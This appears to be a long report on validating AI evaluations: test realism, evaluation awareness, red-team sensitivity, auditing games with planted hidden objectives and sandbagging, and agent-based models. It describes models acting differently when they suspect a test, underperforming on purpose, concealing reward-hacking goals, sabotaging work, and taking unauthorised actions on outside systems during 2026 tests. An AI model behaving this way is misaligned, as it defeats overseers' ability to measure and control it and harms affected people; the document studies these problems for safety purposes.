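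The simulator is least reliable when the new agent does something its predecessor did not, because the simulator then has fewer real results to copy. Yet a developer most needs to learn about this new behaviour. For example, if the old agent never lied, past emails would show how real sellers respond to honest offers but not how they react to a false quote, so the simulated seller's reaction to one would be a guess.

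The limit on an agent's computing is also part of its environment. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that raising the usual limits changed what agents could do and how hard a task they could solve. A test with a low limit can therefore underestimate what an agent can do when users let it work for longer.

### Testing without private conversations

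Outside auditors usually have no access to users' conversations with a developer's models. Williams and colleagues tested a public substitute called WildChat, a collection of chats that volunteers had with older ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024. They replayed 100,000 of the chats with each of three newer models.

The forecasts based on WildChat were less accurate but still informative. They differed from the real rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's recent conversations. They correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Auditors also usually cannot read a model's private reasoning, which can show that a false statement was deliberate. Without that text, the average error for the dishonesty categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance.

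WildChat consists of ChatGPT conversations, so it may suit OpenAI's models better than those of other companies. It also contains nothing like a long negotiation by a purchasing agent, and nobody has shown that a public collection would work for agents.

Outside evaluators with employee-like access could check how closely a company's tests match real use, which is rarely possible from published scores. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun to give such access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models and will publish its own conclusions.

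### Whether the model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, by Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), made the problem widely known. Williams and colleagues used a similar method to study GPT-5.2. They gave complete records of the model's work to a fresh copy of it and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The copy classified 98.9% to 100% of the records from every type of traditional test as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones.

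Most of the tests were recognisable from crude clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Most of the real conversations mistaken for tests came from people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with homework.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not otherwise think about whether it is being tested. Williams and colleagues therefore also searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for two signs of this awareness. The alignment tests in the comparison checked for scheming (secretly working against the developers' wishes) and cheating on tasks.

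| Sign of awareness in GPT-5.2's reasoning | Real conversations | Alignment tests |
|---|---|---|
| States that someone is testing its alignment | 0.018% | 1.2% to 26.8% |
| Considers how others oversee or score it | 0.12% | 61.9% to 76.0% |

In the replayed conversations, both signs were within a factor of 2.6 of their real rates.

An agent that recognises tests could make the measured failure rate far too low. Suppose an agent lies in 1% of the negotiations it thinks are real, and never when it suspects a test. If it recognises 99% of tests, testers will measure a rate of 0.01%. If it also mistakes 5.4% of real negotiations for tests, the true rate will be about 0.95%, or 95 times as high. Running more of the same tests would not correct this error. If testers used replays instead, and the agent took only 5.1% of them for tests, they would measure almost exactly the true rate.

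Nobody has shown that any current model's behaviour differs as much between tests and use as this imaginary agent's does. But models appear to be getting better at recognising tests. Longterm Wiki, which collects findings from other sources, reports that awareness of being tested rose steadily with size across 15 models ranging from 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. A replay that seems real to GPT-5.2 might therefore not seem real to a much stronger model.

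The newest figures come from Anthropic's automated audits, which put its models through invented situations. An investigator with interpretability tools examines the model's internal activity, and a judge scores the signs of test awareness from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model treated the situation as a test and this was connected to a concrete choice it made. According to cheema, who cites the company's documentation, 43% of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more. The figures for earlier models were 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

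These percentages describe the audits and are not estimates for ordinary use. They also depend on how Anthropic measures awareness. Counting a model's remarks about being tested, for example, can mislead. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, reports that Claude Mythos Preview made about 30% more such remarks than Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed the increase mainly to more frequent refusals and a new way of phrasing them, and saw no large change in how the model reasoned about tests. A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

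Testers can try to remove the clues that tell a model it is being tested. Longterm Wiki reports that a filter for unrealistic scenarios reduced this awareness by 47.3% in Petri 2.0, an automated auditing tool. Removing every clue is much harder when an agent can explore its surroundings. In April 2026, AISI reported putting an agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on the institute's research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, identified one of its human operators, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the research there.

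### Whether awareness changes behaviour

A model could recognise every test and still behave as it would in use. Cheema calls this evaluation invariance, and Anthropic asks for it in its document on how Claude should behave. If developers could establish invariance, evaluation awareness would not distort their results. To establish it, they need to compare the model's behaviour when it suspects a test with its behaviour when it does not.

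One approach is to read the model's reasoning. Williams and colleagues used automatic monitors to judge whether GPT-5.2's written reasoning about testing had influenced its decisions, and found such influence more often in alignment tests than in replayed conversations. However, the reasoning a model writes down may leave out what determined its answer.

In a more direct experiment, researchers suppress some of the model's features, which are patterns in its internal activity that each respond to a particular subject. Longterm Wiki describes Anthropic's experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the suppressed features included one for fake or suspicious content. The model mentioned being tested in 80% of runs without suppression and in 0% to 40% with it, depending on the experiment. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%.

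This suggests that some of the model's good behaviour in those tests depended on recognising them as tests. But suspicion is also useful outside tests, for instance when a stranger asks an agent to forward confidential files, so suppressing it could make a model behave worse in real use too. To isolate the effect of test awareness, researchers would have to suppress unrelated features to the same degree and see whether misbehaviour rises by as much.

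Awareness of being tested can also complicate research on training. Longterm Wiki reports that training against scheming made OpenAI's model o3 scheme less, but also raised the rate at which it showed this awareness from 2.3% to 4.5%. Part of the improvement could therefore come from the model getting better at noticing when someone is checking.

There is less evidence for the newest models. cheema's main complaint about the Mythos 5.2 results is that Anthropic reports how often evaluation awareness affected a choice, but barely indicates whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, a reader cannot tell whether to adjust the measured rate of misbehaviour up or down. AISI, which has tested whether several Claude models would sabotage safety research, calls evaluation awareness a key issue for alignment evaluations and for model evaluations more broadly.

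A model that suspects it is being tested could behave worse than it would in use, although many people assume it behaves better. For example, a buying agent that believes the sellers are computer programs might lie to them freely because it sees no one to harm. The test would then exaggerate the danger to real sellers. The result would still be a warning, because an agent can also mistake a real situation for a simulated one and might then lie to real sellers.

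### Realism against containment

Many of the changes that make a test more realistic also make it more dangerous. For example, AISI gave agents internet access in a test of their hacking ability because a real attacker would have it. In several tests during 2026, AI models took unauthorised action on real outside systems. Anthropic reported that in some of these cases, testers had told its models that they were in a simulation.

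AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened control over internet access, began monitoring tests while they run, and reassessed how it designs tests and their environments (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). By October it was able to resume most of its testing.

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blames weak operational security, as well as the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company strengthened its containment and monitoring and developed practices for outside testers. According to Fortune (2026), it also built a system that scans a model's actions during a test, blocks anything that looks like an attempt to escape, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also cut off most outgoing internet traffic and moved about 150 product engineers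 to security work. OpenAI introduced monitoring that alerts its staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity and pauses the model if they cannot resolve the alert in that time.

Anthropic also agreed to an independent investigation by METR. The agreement covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, which should help METR judge whether the behaviour was unusual.

These changes were necessary, but they reduce fidelity in some ways. An agent without internet access cannot show how it would use the internet. If a monitor ends a run at the first attempt to escape, testers learn that the agent tried but not how far it would have got. The agent may also infer from unusual restrictions that it is in a test. The loss is smaller if customers use the agent under the same restrictions and monitor, because both are then part of the system the firm wants to assess.

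In the hacking tests, Anthropic's models also ran without the safeguards that its released models have, as is standard for such tests. This is appropriate for finding out what a model could do if an attacker got past the safeguards, but it is much weaker evidence of how often the released product would do harm.

Simulated tools avoid part of the conflict, since an agent can attack an invented server without hurting anyone. In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks tamper with software that other people install. The comparison is probably more reliable than the rates themselves, because every model faced the same artificial features, although a model that was better at recognising those features could still distort it. Read-only access to real services is a compromise, but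 an agent can still leak information in the web address it requests.

The firm with the purchasing agent can combine these methods. It could start with replayed emails and simulated sellers, then let the agent negotiate with a few real sellers while an employee reads every message before it goes out. The payment program would keep the agent's spending within 500 dollars throughout. The trial with real sellers would have real inputs and a nearly real environment, but the employee would have to stop any lie before it reached a seller, so the firm would never see how the seller would have responded or what the agent would have written next.

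## What red teams can and cannot show

A trial with a few real sellers will probably miss a failure that occurs once in 100,000 negotiations. A red team can look for that failure by playing the sellers most likely to provoke it. If the team plays 500 such sellers and the purchasing agent lies to 60 of them, the firm knows that the agent can lie, but it cannot conclude that the agent will lie to 12% of real sellers, because the team chose its sellers to tempt the agent.

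*Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) distinguishes debug testing from operational testing. Debug testers probe wherever they expect failures, while operational testers draw inputs in the same proportions as real use, so only operational testing supports failure-rate bounds. Debug testing may find more failures, but fixing them barely improves reliability if they almost never occur in use.

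As Frankl and colleagues acknowledge, this comparison treats all failures as equally serious. It also assumes a fixed mix of inputs, but attackers change that mix. A seller who discovers a story that makes the agent reveal its budget will tell it in every negotiation, and others may copy it. If somebody could profit from a failure, a red team's success in causing it is a serious warning, even if the failure has never happened in ordinary use.

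### When the search finds nothing

A failed search is only as informative as the search was sensitive. Sensitivity is the probability that a search finds a flaw of a given kind when the flaw is there. Imagine 1,000 agents, 200 of which have a certain flaw, and a red team with a sensitivity of 75%. The team finds the flaw in 150 agents and misses it in 50. It also finds nothing in the 800 sound agents. Of the 850 agents that pass, 50 therefore have the flaw, or about 6%. In general, if *p* is the probability of a flaw before the search and *s* is the sensitivity, the probability after a failed search is

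*p*(1 − *s*) / (*p*(1 − *s*) + 1 − *p*)

With *p* at 20%, the result depends heavily on *s*:

| Sensitivity | Chance that the flaw remains |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20% |
| 25% | 15.8% |
| 50% | 11.1% |
| 75% | 5.9% |
| 95% | 1.2% |

Testers rarely know *s*. If they think every value from 0 to 100% is equally likely, they can use the average of 50% for a single search, which leaves an 11% chance of a flaw.

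A second failed search is further evidence against a flaw only if it could have found the flaw when the first search missed it. Suppose the flaw has a 20% chance of existing and each search has a sensitivity of 75%. If the searches are independent, two failures reduce that chance to 1.5%. But the 75% might instead mean there is a 75% chance that the team's methods always find this flaw and a 25% chance that they never do. The first failure would still reduce the chance to 6%, but a hundred more searches with the same methods would not reduce it further.

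Something similar happened after Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009. Two ships listened for the flight recorders' acoustic beacons for 31 days and heard nothing. In *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014) describe how they later applied the same rule to every possible location of the wreck. The more likely a failed search was to have found the wreck at a location, the more they lowered that location's probability. In a published comment, Welsh (2014) observes that the ships seem to have passed over the crash site, but the beacons had failed. More listening would not have helped. The *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper* (2014) agrees that a single calculation should have allowed both for broken beacons and for working ones that the ships missed. Searchers found the wreck in 2011, after a week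 of searching with different equipment.

The formula also assumes that the team never reports a flaw in a sound agent. This is reasonable for a false price in an email, which anyone can check, but less so for a judgement that an agent has a hidden aim. If the team wrongly flags half the sound agents, only 400 of them pass, along with 50 flawed ones. The chance that a passing agent has the flaw is then 11% instead of 6%.

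### Planting a flaw

Stone and colleagues note that searchers often have to guess how well their equipment works, because nobody has tested it on the object they are looking for. Red teams can run such a test. One group trains a known flaw into a model, and another group tries to find it without being told what it is. The share of planted flaws found is an estimate of *s*. If the test includes some sound models, it also measures how often the searchers raise false alarms.

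In 2025, Anthropic held an auditing game of this kind, in which four human teams had to discover a language model's hidden objective. The objective was to exploit biases in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. A reward model might, for example, favour answers that end with a film recommendation. As Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) explain in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Anthropic first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 such biases, then trained it to exploit them and to conceal that it was doing so.

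Three of the four teams found the model's flaw, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). That suggests a sensitivity of 75%, but with only four teams the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 99%. If a flaw had a 20% chance of being present before the audit, the chance after one team found nothing could be anywhere from 17% to 0.2%. All four teams also examined the same model, so the result is weak evidence about other flaws.

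The same flaw can be harder to find when researchers plant it differently. In the open replication, researchers trained a Llama model towards the same objective using a somewhat different method. Two questioning techniques had exposed information about the biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples from Anthropic's model, but they exposed almost nothing in the replica.

### Automated auditors

Human teams are expensive and can't replay a game once they know the answer, but AI agents can start afresh each time. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that could chat with the model from the 2025 game, search its training data and examine its internal activity. The agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. Interpretability and the training-data search were its most important tools.

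Pooling the findings of many runs raised the success rate to 42%. Four independent runs would reach that figure if someone could always recognise the right answer among their findings. The runs were probably not independent, since Anthropic reports that the agents tended to fixate on early ideas. Anthropic had also used this game while developing the agent, which may have inflated the result.

A different agent held hundreds of conversations with each model and uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours, although a person had to review the transcripts. A third built tests for behaviours that researchers had already named, and 88% of its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. That task is easier because the agent is given the behaviour to look for.

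AuditBench allows a broader comparison. It contains 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The models were also trained not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigates each model and makes ten guesses, succeeding if any is right. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool, in which a second AI model writes many varied prompts. Interpretability tools helped with some models, but less than the prompt-writing tool did.

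The way the developers had trained the behaviour mattered about as much as the tool. Averaged across tools, success ranged from 22.2% for the hardest combination of training methods to 51.3% for the easiest. The table converts some of these rates into the chance that a flaw remains after a failed search, starting from 20%:

| Search | Planted flaws found | Chance that the flaw remains |
|---|---|---|
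| Anthropic's investigator, one run | 13% | 18% |
| AuditBench, hardest training methods | 22.2% | 16% |
| AuditBench, chat alone | 35.5% | 14% |
| Anthropic's investigator, pooled runs | 42% | 13% |
| AuditBench, best tool | 58.0% | 10% |
| Anthropic's red-teaming agent | 70% | 7% |

Averages like these hide large differences between flaws. Sheshadri and colleagues report that on one model, which was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in 15 of 16 with another tool. Extra information can also distract the agent. When it received summaries of conversations produced by Petri, it recognised excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60. A red team's sensitivity therefore depends on the combination of flaw and method.

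Human judgement still adds a good deal to automated audits. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic, without training them to hide it. A researcher working with an automated auditor correctly distinguished all three from two harmless models within two hours. On its own, the auditor flagged only one saboteur. Its notes on individual conversations almost always mentioned the sabotage, but it lost this evidence when it condensed about 2,100 conversations into a report. Treutlein and colleagues also warn that the audit's scores are useful only for comparing models, because the absolute values depend on an arbitrary mix of adversarial prompts.

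Testers did much worse in a game about concealment. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) describe five models, two of which had been trained to score below their real ability on certain tests. After 160 person-hours, the testers had caught one of the two underperformers, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three harmless models. After another 80 hours, in which they could also retrain the models, they had classified two of the five correctly, up from one. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that so few models and a single team of testers cannot yield a reliable detection rate.

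A low detection rate can also mean that the flaw was barely present. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 AuditBench models before using them. Only seven showed their planted behaviour in more than half of the situations meant to trigger it, and much more often than an ordinary model did. The paper's auditing method then worked on all seven, but seven successes are still compatible with a method that misses up to 35% of such flaws.

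### Whether planted flaws resemble real ones

These measurements would overstate a red team's sensitivity if planted flaws were easier to find than flaws that arise by accident in training or that a capable model conceals. There is good evidence that many planted flaws are easier to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared the internal activity of 33 models before and after training that planted a behaviour, and reliably identified the subject of that training from the differences. Ordinary training covers many subjects at once and would leave much weaker traces.

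A model with a planted flaw can also expose it by leaking details from its training documents. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* found that some of the smaller AuditBench models mentioned a fictional AI system or company from those documents in 15.2% of their outputs, often for no reason. Other researchers replied that a tool that looks for such leaks detects 73% of AuditBench's behaviours, more than any other tool. A naturally occurring flaw would not come with invented documents to leak, so the 73% is weak evidence of how well the tool would find one. Some commenters thought that Arcadia's broader evidence of damage to the models was weak, and an AuditBench author noted that the benchmark's main results came from its larger models.

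The most systematic evidence comes from *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026). They trained 61 small models with seven techniques and measured how easily interpretability tools could identify the planted behaviour. The most realistic technique mixed examples of the behaviour into the model's normal training, as less than 2.5% of the data. This often made the behaviour harder to identify, even when the model displayed it just as strongly. But the ranking of the techniques changed from one behaviour to the next, so no single correction can be applied to results from planted flaws. The models had only about a billion parameters and the behaviours were harmless, such as a preference for Italian food, so the size of the effect in a large model is unknown.

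*Lessons from building a model organism testbed* gives a reason to expect the problem to persist. It argues that researchers plant flaws because they cannot find real examples by watching how models behave, but that they can confirm a planted flaw is present only if it shows up in behaviour.

One reply is to make planted flaws as hard to find as possible. According to *Three types of model organism*, a method that works against a worst-case model should also work against the real models people worry about. Taylor and colleagues think that flaws trained in directly may be harder to spot than accidental ones, because a model that underperforms on purpose might reveal its plan in its written reasoning. But *Three types of model organism* lists AuditBench as a worst-case set, and the leaks in AuditBench show that a model's flaws can be hard to find in one way and easy to find in another.

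Another reply is to plant each flaw in many ways and report the full range of results. *The Model Organism Lottery* recommends this in its summary and advises against drawing conclusions from any single model. A method's sensitivity to natural flaws may fall outside that range, but a method that fails whenever the training changes is clearly unreliable.

If planted flaws are easier to find than natural ones, a red team that misses half of the planted flaws should expect to miss at least half of the natural ones. A poor result is therefore strong evidence against relying on the team, while a good result is weaker evidence for it. Anthropic reports that its red-teaming agent also found unplanned behaviours in Claude 4 models, so the agent can find some natural flaws, but nobody can calculate its detection rate without knowing how many it missed. Any feasible search has practically no chance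 of finding the cryptographically hidden behaviours that Goldwasser and colleagues describe, and a model that recognises an audit may behave well until the audit ends.

### How hard the testers tried

Red teams also test for abilities, such as being able to carry out a cyberattack. Bringing out what a model can do is called elicitation, and it can involve improving the model's instructions, giving it tools, allowing it more computing time or training it further. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, proposes putting as much effort into elicitation as a motivated attacker would. It acknowledges that more effort will always improve the result somewhat, so there is no natural stopping point.

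The choice of method can matter more than the number of hours a red team spends. In the game about hidden underperformance, prompting did not reliably restore the models' scores, but training on a single correct answer from the same test restored them fully. The same training sometimes improved harmless models too, so a higher score afterwards did not prove that a model had been holding back. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) cites findings by METR that on some tasks the elicitation method made much more difference than the model version. It also shows how small shortfalls compound. If nine independent aspects of a test each bring out 90% of what a model could achieve, the whole test brings out only 39%. In practice the aspects interact, so this is only an illustration.

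Gringras and Salahshoor conclude that a claim about a model's abilities is only a claim about one test set-up if it leaves out how the testers elicited those abilities. Published research often omits this information. Only 18.4% of the full papers they examined gave the date of testing, and only 21.2% of those on reasoning models stated whether reasoning was switched on.

"We could not make it do X" is therefore incomplete unless it states the effort spent, the method and the date. A usable version might read, "In November 2026, three people spent 160 hours prompting the agent, without retraining it, and could not make it reveal its budget." If 10,000 sellers later try for an hour each, they will together spend more than 60 times as long. If somebody publishes a better technique in December, the statement will still be true, but the firm will have to repeat the search before relying on the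 statement. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) judged that tests in general could not yet rule out a given harmful ability or behaviour.

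## Validating agent-based models of many interacting AI systems

A firm can test its purchasing agent against one seller at a time and still not learn what happens when many agents react to one another. An example with just two simple pricing programs shows why.

Seller A's program checks a rival's price for a box of coffee every hour and charges 2% less. Seller B has better reviews, so its program charges 5% more than the rival. Both rules look harmless. If a tester sets each program against a rival that always charges 10 dollars, A settles at 9.80 and B at 10.50. But when the two programs watch each other, each full round multiplies both prices by

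0.98 × 1.05 = 1.029

Prices double in about 24 rounds, and after 100 rounds a $10 box costs about $174. Something similar happened on Amazon in 2011, when two booksellers' programs pushed the price of a biology textbook above $23 million.

Anyone who knows both rules can predict this spiral by multiplication. No such formula exists for language models that bargain by email as sellers, so researchers have to run them together. The coffee example also leaves out the buyers, who would stop buying long before the price reached 174 dollars. To find out where the price would stop rising, a researcher has to add simulated buyers and check that they behave like real ones.

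### Building a model and writing it down

To build an agent-based model, a researcher decides which actors to include, what each knows, what rule each follows and in what order they act. A computer then runs the rules many times, usually with some random choices, and the researcher looks at the resulting pattern.

The political scientist Robert Axelrod built a very simple agent-based model in the 1990s to study how cultures spread. It has 100 villages on a 10 by 10 grid. Each village has five attributes, such as dress or religion, and each attribute has one of 15 values. The program randomly picks a village, one of its neighbours and one attribute. If the two villages match on that attribute, the first village copies another attribute on which they differ. Villages that already have much in common therefore influence each other more often. A run ends when all neighbours are either identical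 or completely different. Although every interaction makes two neighbours more alike, runs ended with an average of 20 separate cultural regions.

Few models can be described in one paragraph. Ecologists therefore developed a standard format called ODD, for "Overview, Design concepts, Details", which Grimm, Railsback and colleagues (2020), in *The ODD Protocol for Describing Agent-Based and Other Simulation Models*, brought up to date. A description in this format has seven parts:

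1. the model's purpose, and the real patterns it should reproduce;
2. the actors and places in it, the variables that describe them, and the scale in time and space;
3. what happens in each step, and in what order;
4. the ideas behind the design, such as how the actors learn or adapt;
5. the starting conditions;
6. any outside data that the model reads while running;
7. the full details of every process.

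An ODD (Overview, Design concepts, Details) description should let a stranger rebuild the model without seeing its code. Grimm and colleagues admit that many are too sloppy for that, because modellers tend to describe the model they have in mind. Their motto is "Describe what the program does, not what you think the model does".

### Rebuilding a model to check it

Rebuilding can reveal which details matter. Axtell, Axelrod and colleagues (1996), in *Aligning Simulation Models*, tried to reproduce Axelrod's results with Sugarscape, a much larger model in which agents also move, eat, trade and fight. They switched off everything that Axelrod's model lacked, put in his rule for copying attributes, and compared the number of surviving regions in 12 set-ups. These are the five in which the averages differed most:

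| Grid | Attributes | Values per attribute | Axelrod's model | Sugarscape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 5 | 10 | 3.2 | 5.3 |
| 10 × 10 | 5 | 15 | 20.0 | 21.3 |
| 10 × 10 | 10 | 15 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 15 | 15 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 20 × 20 | 5 | 15 | 16.25 | 9.23 |

Only the last difference was statistically significant. Axtell and colleagues traced it to a detail they had noticed earlier and thought too small to matter. Sugarscape shuffled its list of agents and let each act once before any acted again, while Axelrod's program drew a new agent at random every time, so some acted several times in a row. When they changed Sugarscape to draw agents the same way, all the results matched. The exercise took about 60 hours, and the rebuilders had to meet Axelrod to clear up points his written account left open.

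Axtell and colleagues distinguish three grades of agreement between models. Two models can give identical numbers, which is unlikely when chance plays a part. They can give results that are statistically indistinguishable. Or they can agree only on relationships, for example that larger grids eventually have fewer regions. Axtell and colleagues note that the second grade is easier to reach with fewer runs, because differences are then harder to detect. The averages of 3.2 and 5.3 counted as a match with only ten runs each.

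Agreement between two programs also says nothing about real villages. It guards against mistakes in the code and against results that hang on an unnoticed choice, and such mistakes do occur. When researchers began to repeat published agent-based models, they almost never succeeded, and some findings turned out to be software bugs, according to Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*

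### Comparing a model with data

Most models contain numbers that nobody can measure directly, such as how quickly coffee buyers give up as the price rises. Modellers choose values that make the output match known data, which is called calibration. A good match is then no surprise, because a model with enough adjustable numbers can match almost anything. So modellers hold back some data to test the model. They might calibrate a coffee market on sales from January to September and then predict October to December. The held-back data can serve as a test only once, because if the prediction fails and the modeller adjusts the model until it succeeds, those three months have become calibration data too.

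Sensitivity analysis means varying the inputs within their plausible ranges to see how much the output changes. In the coffee example, prices rise forever if seller B's markup is above about 2.04% and fall forever if it is below that. Someone who knows only that the markup is "around 2%" therefore cannot predict whether prices will rise or fall.

A stricter test requires a model to reproduce several patterns at once. *Pattern-oriented modeling of agent-based complex systems* (Grimm, Revilla and colleagues, 2005) drew this approach from ecology. A modeller of the coffee market might require the model to match the average price, the frequency of price changes, the number of sellers going out of business and the response to a bad harvest. If a wrong model has a one in five chance of matching each pattern by luck, and the patterns are independent, it has a one in 625 chance of matching all four.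 Total revenue would add little as a further pattern if the model already matched the average price and the quantity sold, because those two largely determine revenue.

### What uncertain inputs did to an epidemic model

CovidSim, an agent-based model from Imperial College London, simulates people who infect one another in households, schools, universities and workplaces. Its forecasts helped persuade the British government to try to suppress Covid-19 in March 2020. Other researchers later varied 60 of its 940 input parameters in trial runs, picked the 19 that seemed to matter most, and ran the model 3,000 times for each of two scenarios. In both scenarios, the government switches restrictions on and off according to the number of new intensive care patients each week.

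| | Strict control | Looser control |
|---|---|---|
| People infected by each case at the start | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Weekly patients that switch restrictions on / off | 60 / 15 | 400 / 300 |
| Average spread of the inputs | 19.5% | 19.5% |
| Average spread of the forecast deaths | 61.0% | 38.7% |
| Amplification | 3.1 times | 2.0 times |

The moderate spread in the inputs, measured as the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean, became two or three times as large in the forecast. Imperial's original report gave a single figure of 8,700 deaths for the strict scenario. The average of the new runs was almost double that, and a few unlikely runs gave five or six times as many. Three inputs explained about half of the variation under strict control and two-thirds under looser control: the time before an infected person becomes infectious, the effect of social distancing, and the delay before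 sick people isolate.

Even these wide ranges did not cover Britain's actual deaths well. In both scenarios the simulated epidemic took off too slowly. Varying the parameters could not fix this because it does not change the model's structure or the assumed scenario. However, the original report argued that the government would have to combine several measures and that doing nothing would be disastrous. It did not claim to predict the death count, and a comparison of policies can be right even when the individual numbers are far off.

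CovidSim was also adapted from a model of pandemic influenza. *Enhancing Covid-19 Decision-Making by Creating an Assurance Case for Simulation Models* (2020) argues that reusing a model for a new disease needs its own justification, including evidence that the old parameter values still apply. It quotes the Imperial report's lead author describing the code as "all in my head, completely undocumented", the problem ODD was meant to solve.

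### Good forecasts from different rules

Economists have had more success testing models against held-back data. Poledna, Miess and colleagues (2023), in *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model*, simulated the Austrian economy with millions of agents, including households, banks, a government and firms in 64 industries. They took most of the parameters directly from official statistics, so they could not simply tune the model until it fitted. For each forecast, they set the model to the state of the economy in a given quarter and ran it forward many times with random shocks. They then compared the results with what happened next.

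Poledna and colleagues compared their model's forecasts with those of two standard methods. One, vector autoregression, predicts each quantity from the recent values of all of them. The other, a type of model that many central banks use, derives the economy's path from the decisions of households and firms that plan rationally. They found that their model could compete with both in forecasting output, inflation, consumption and investment, and believe it was the first agent-based model to do so. *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model* (Farmer, 2024) added housing and more varied households to the model, and calibrated it for all 38 countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich nations. On held-out data, the extended model forecast clearly better than both the original and a simple statistical method.

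The earlier model's accuracy may not mean that its agents' rules are roughly right. *Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone* (2026) describes a rival simulation of the same country, in which firms are born, compete and die. Both models use tables of what each of the 64 industries buys from the others, and both assume that firms combine labour, capital and materials in fixed proportions. They differ in nearly everything else, and the earlier model needed about 183,000 times as many agent-steps. Yet the paper reports that the newer model's forecasts are competitive. It concludes that the accuracy comes mainly from the tables, and that the more realistic behaviour in the earlier model does not appear to improve its forecasts of output.

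Different rules can reproduce the same data, which modellers call equifinality. As Larooij and Törnberg put it, an agent-based model can show that a mechanism is sufficient to produce a pattern, but not that it is necessary.

Equifinality is a serious problem for someone who wants to change a system, though it matters little for short-term forecasts. Suppose a regulator sees coffee prices rising by 2.9% an hour. The two pricing programs could be driving the increase, or a roaster could be raising its wholesale price by 2.9% every hour and both sellers passing it on. A model of either process would fit the record and forecast the next hour equally well. But if the regulator makes seller A charge a fixed price, the spiral stops in the first case, while seller B's price keeps rising in the second. Safety questions are mostly about the effects of such changes, since people want to know what will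 happen when they add agents to a market, replace them or restrict them. A forecast under unchanged conditions is weak evidence about those effects, and an experiment that changes one rule is much better.

### Language models as stand-ins for people

Social scientists have long complained that simulated people who follow a few fixed rules are too crude. Since 2023, many researchers have used language models instead. They give each agent a description of a person, a memory and a way of making plans, and let the agents talk to each other.

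Language models are appealing as simulated agents because they can refer back to an earlier quarrel, change position during an argument, and respond to situations for which no programmer wrote a rule. Several studies have given them tasks that psychologists and economists had already given to people, such as games in which players have to trust one another or divide a sum of money, so the results can be compared with human ones. Larooij and Törnberg, who are sceptical overall, accept that language models might help researchers study how stories and institutions shape what people do, which older simulations could hardly address.

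Their objection is that hardly anybody has checked. They reviewed 35 studies in which several language-model agents interact and are supposed to behave like people:

- 15 studies relied entirely on subjective checks, such as whether the behaviour looked believable to experts, paid online workers or another language model.
- 22 used subjective checks as their only main method, a group that includes those 15.
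- None did the sensitivity analysis that Larooij and Törnberg consider necessary, largely because so many runs would be expensive.
- Most drew their conclusions from a single run.

Believability is a poor test because people are bad at telling whether a machine wrote a text. Side-by-side comparisons with real conversations show that the agents write longer and more polite messages than people do. Many of the more rigorous studies also measured the wrong thing, by checking whether simulated posts read like real ones. Researchers usually simulate a social network to predict what a change in its algorithm would do, which depends on when users react and to whom.

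One study tested whether agents follow an early like or dislike, as people do on Reddit. They did, but more strongly than people. Anyone using these agents to estimate how fast a rumour spreads would get the direction of the effect right but probably overestimate the speed.

Language models also weaken modellers' best safeguard, which is testing against held-back data. A model trained on accounts of an event may reproduce them, and a researcher could mistake this for a successful prediction. Hiding names and dates helps somewhat. One simulation of war compared anonymous countries with named ones. The only completely safe test is an event that took place after the training data ends.

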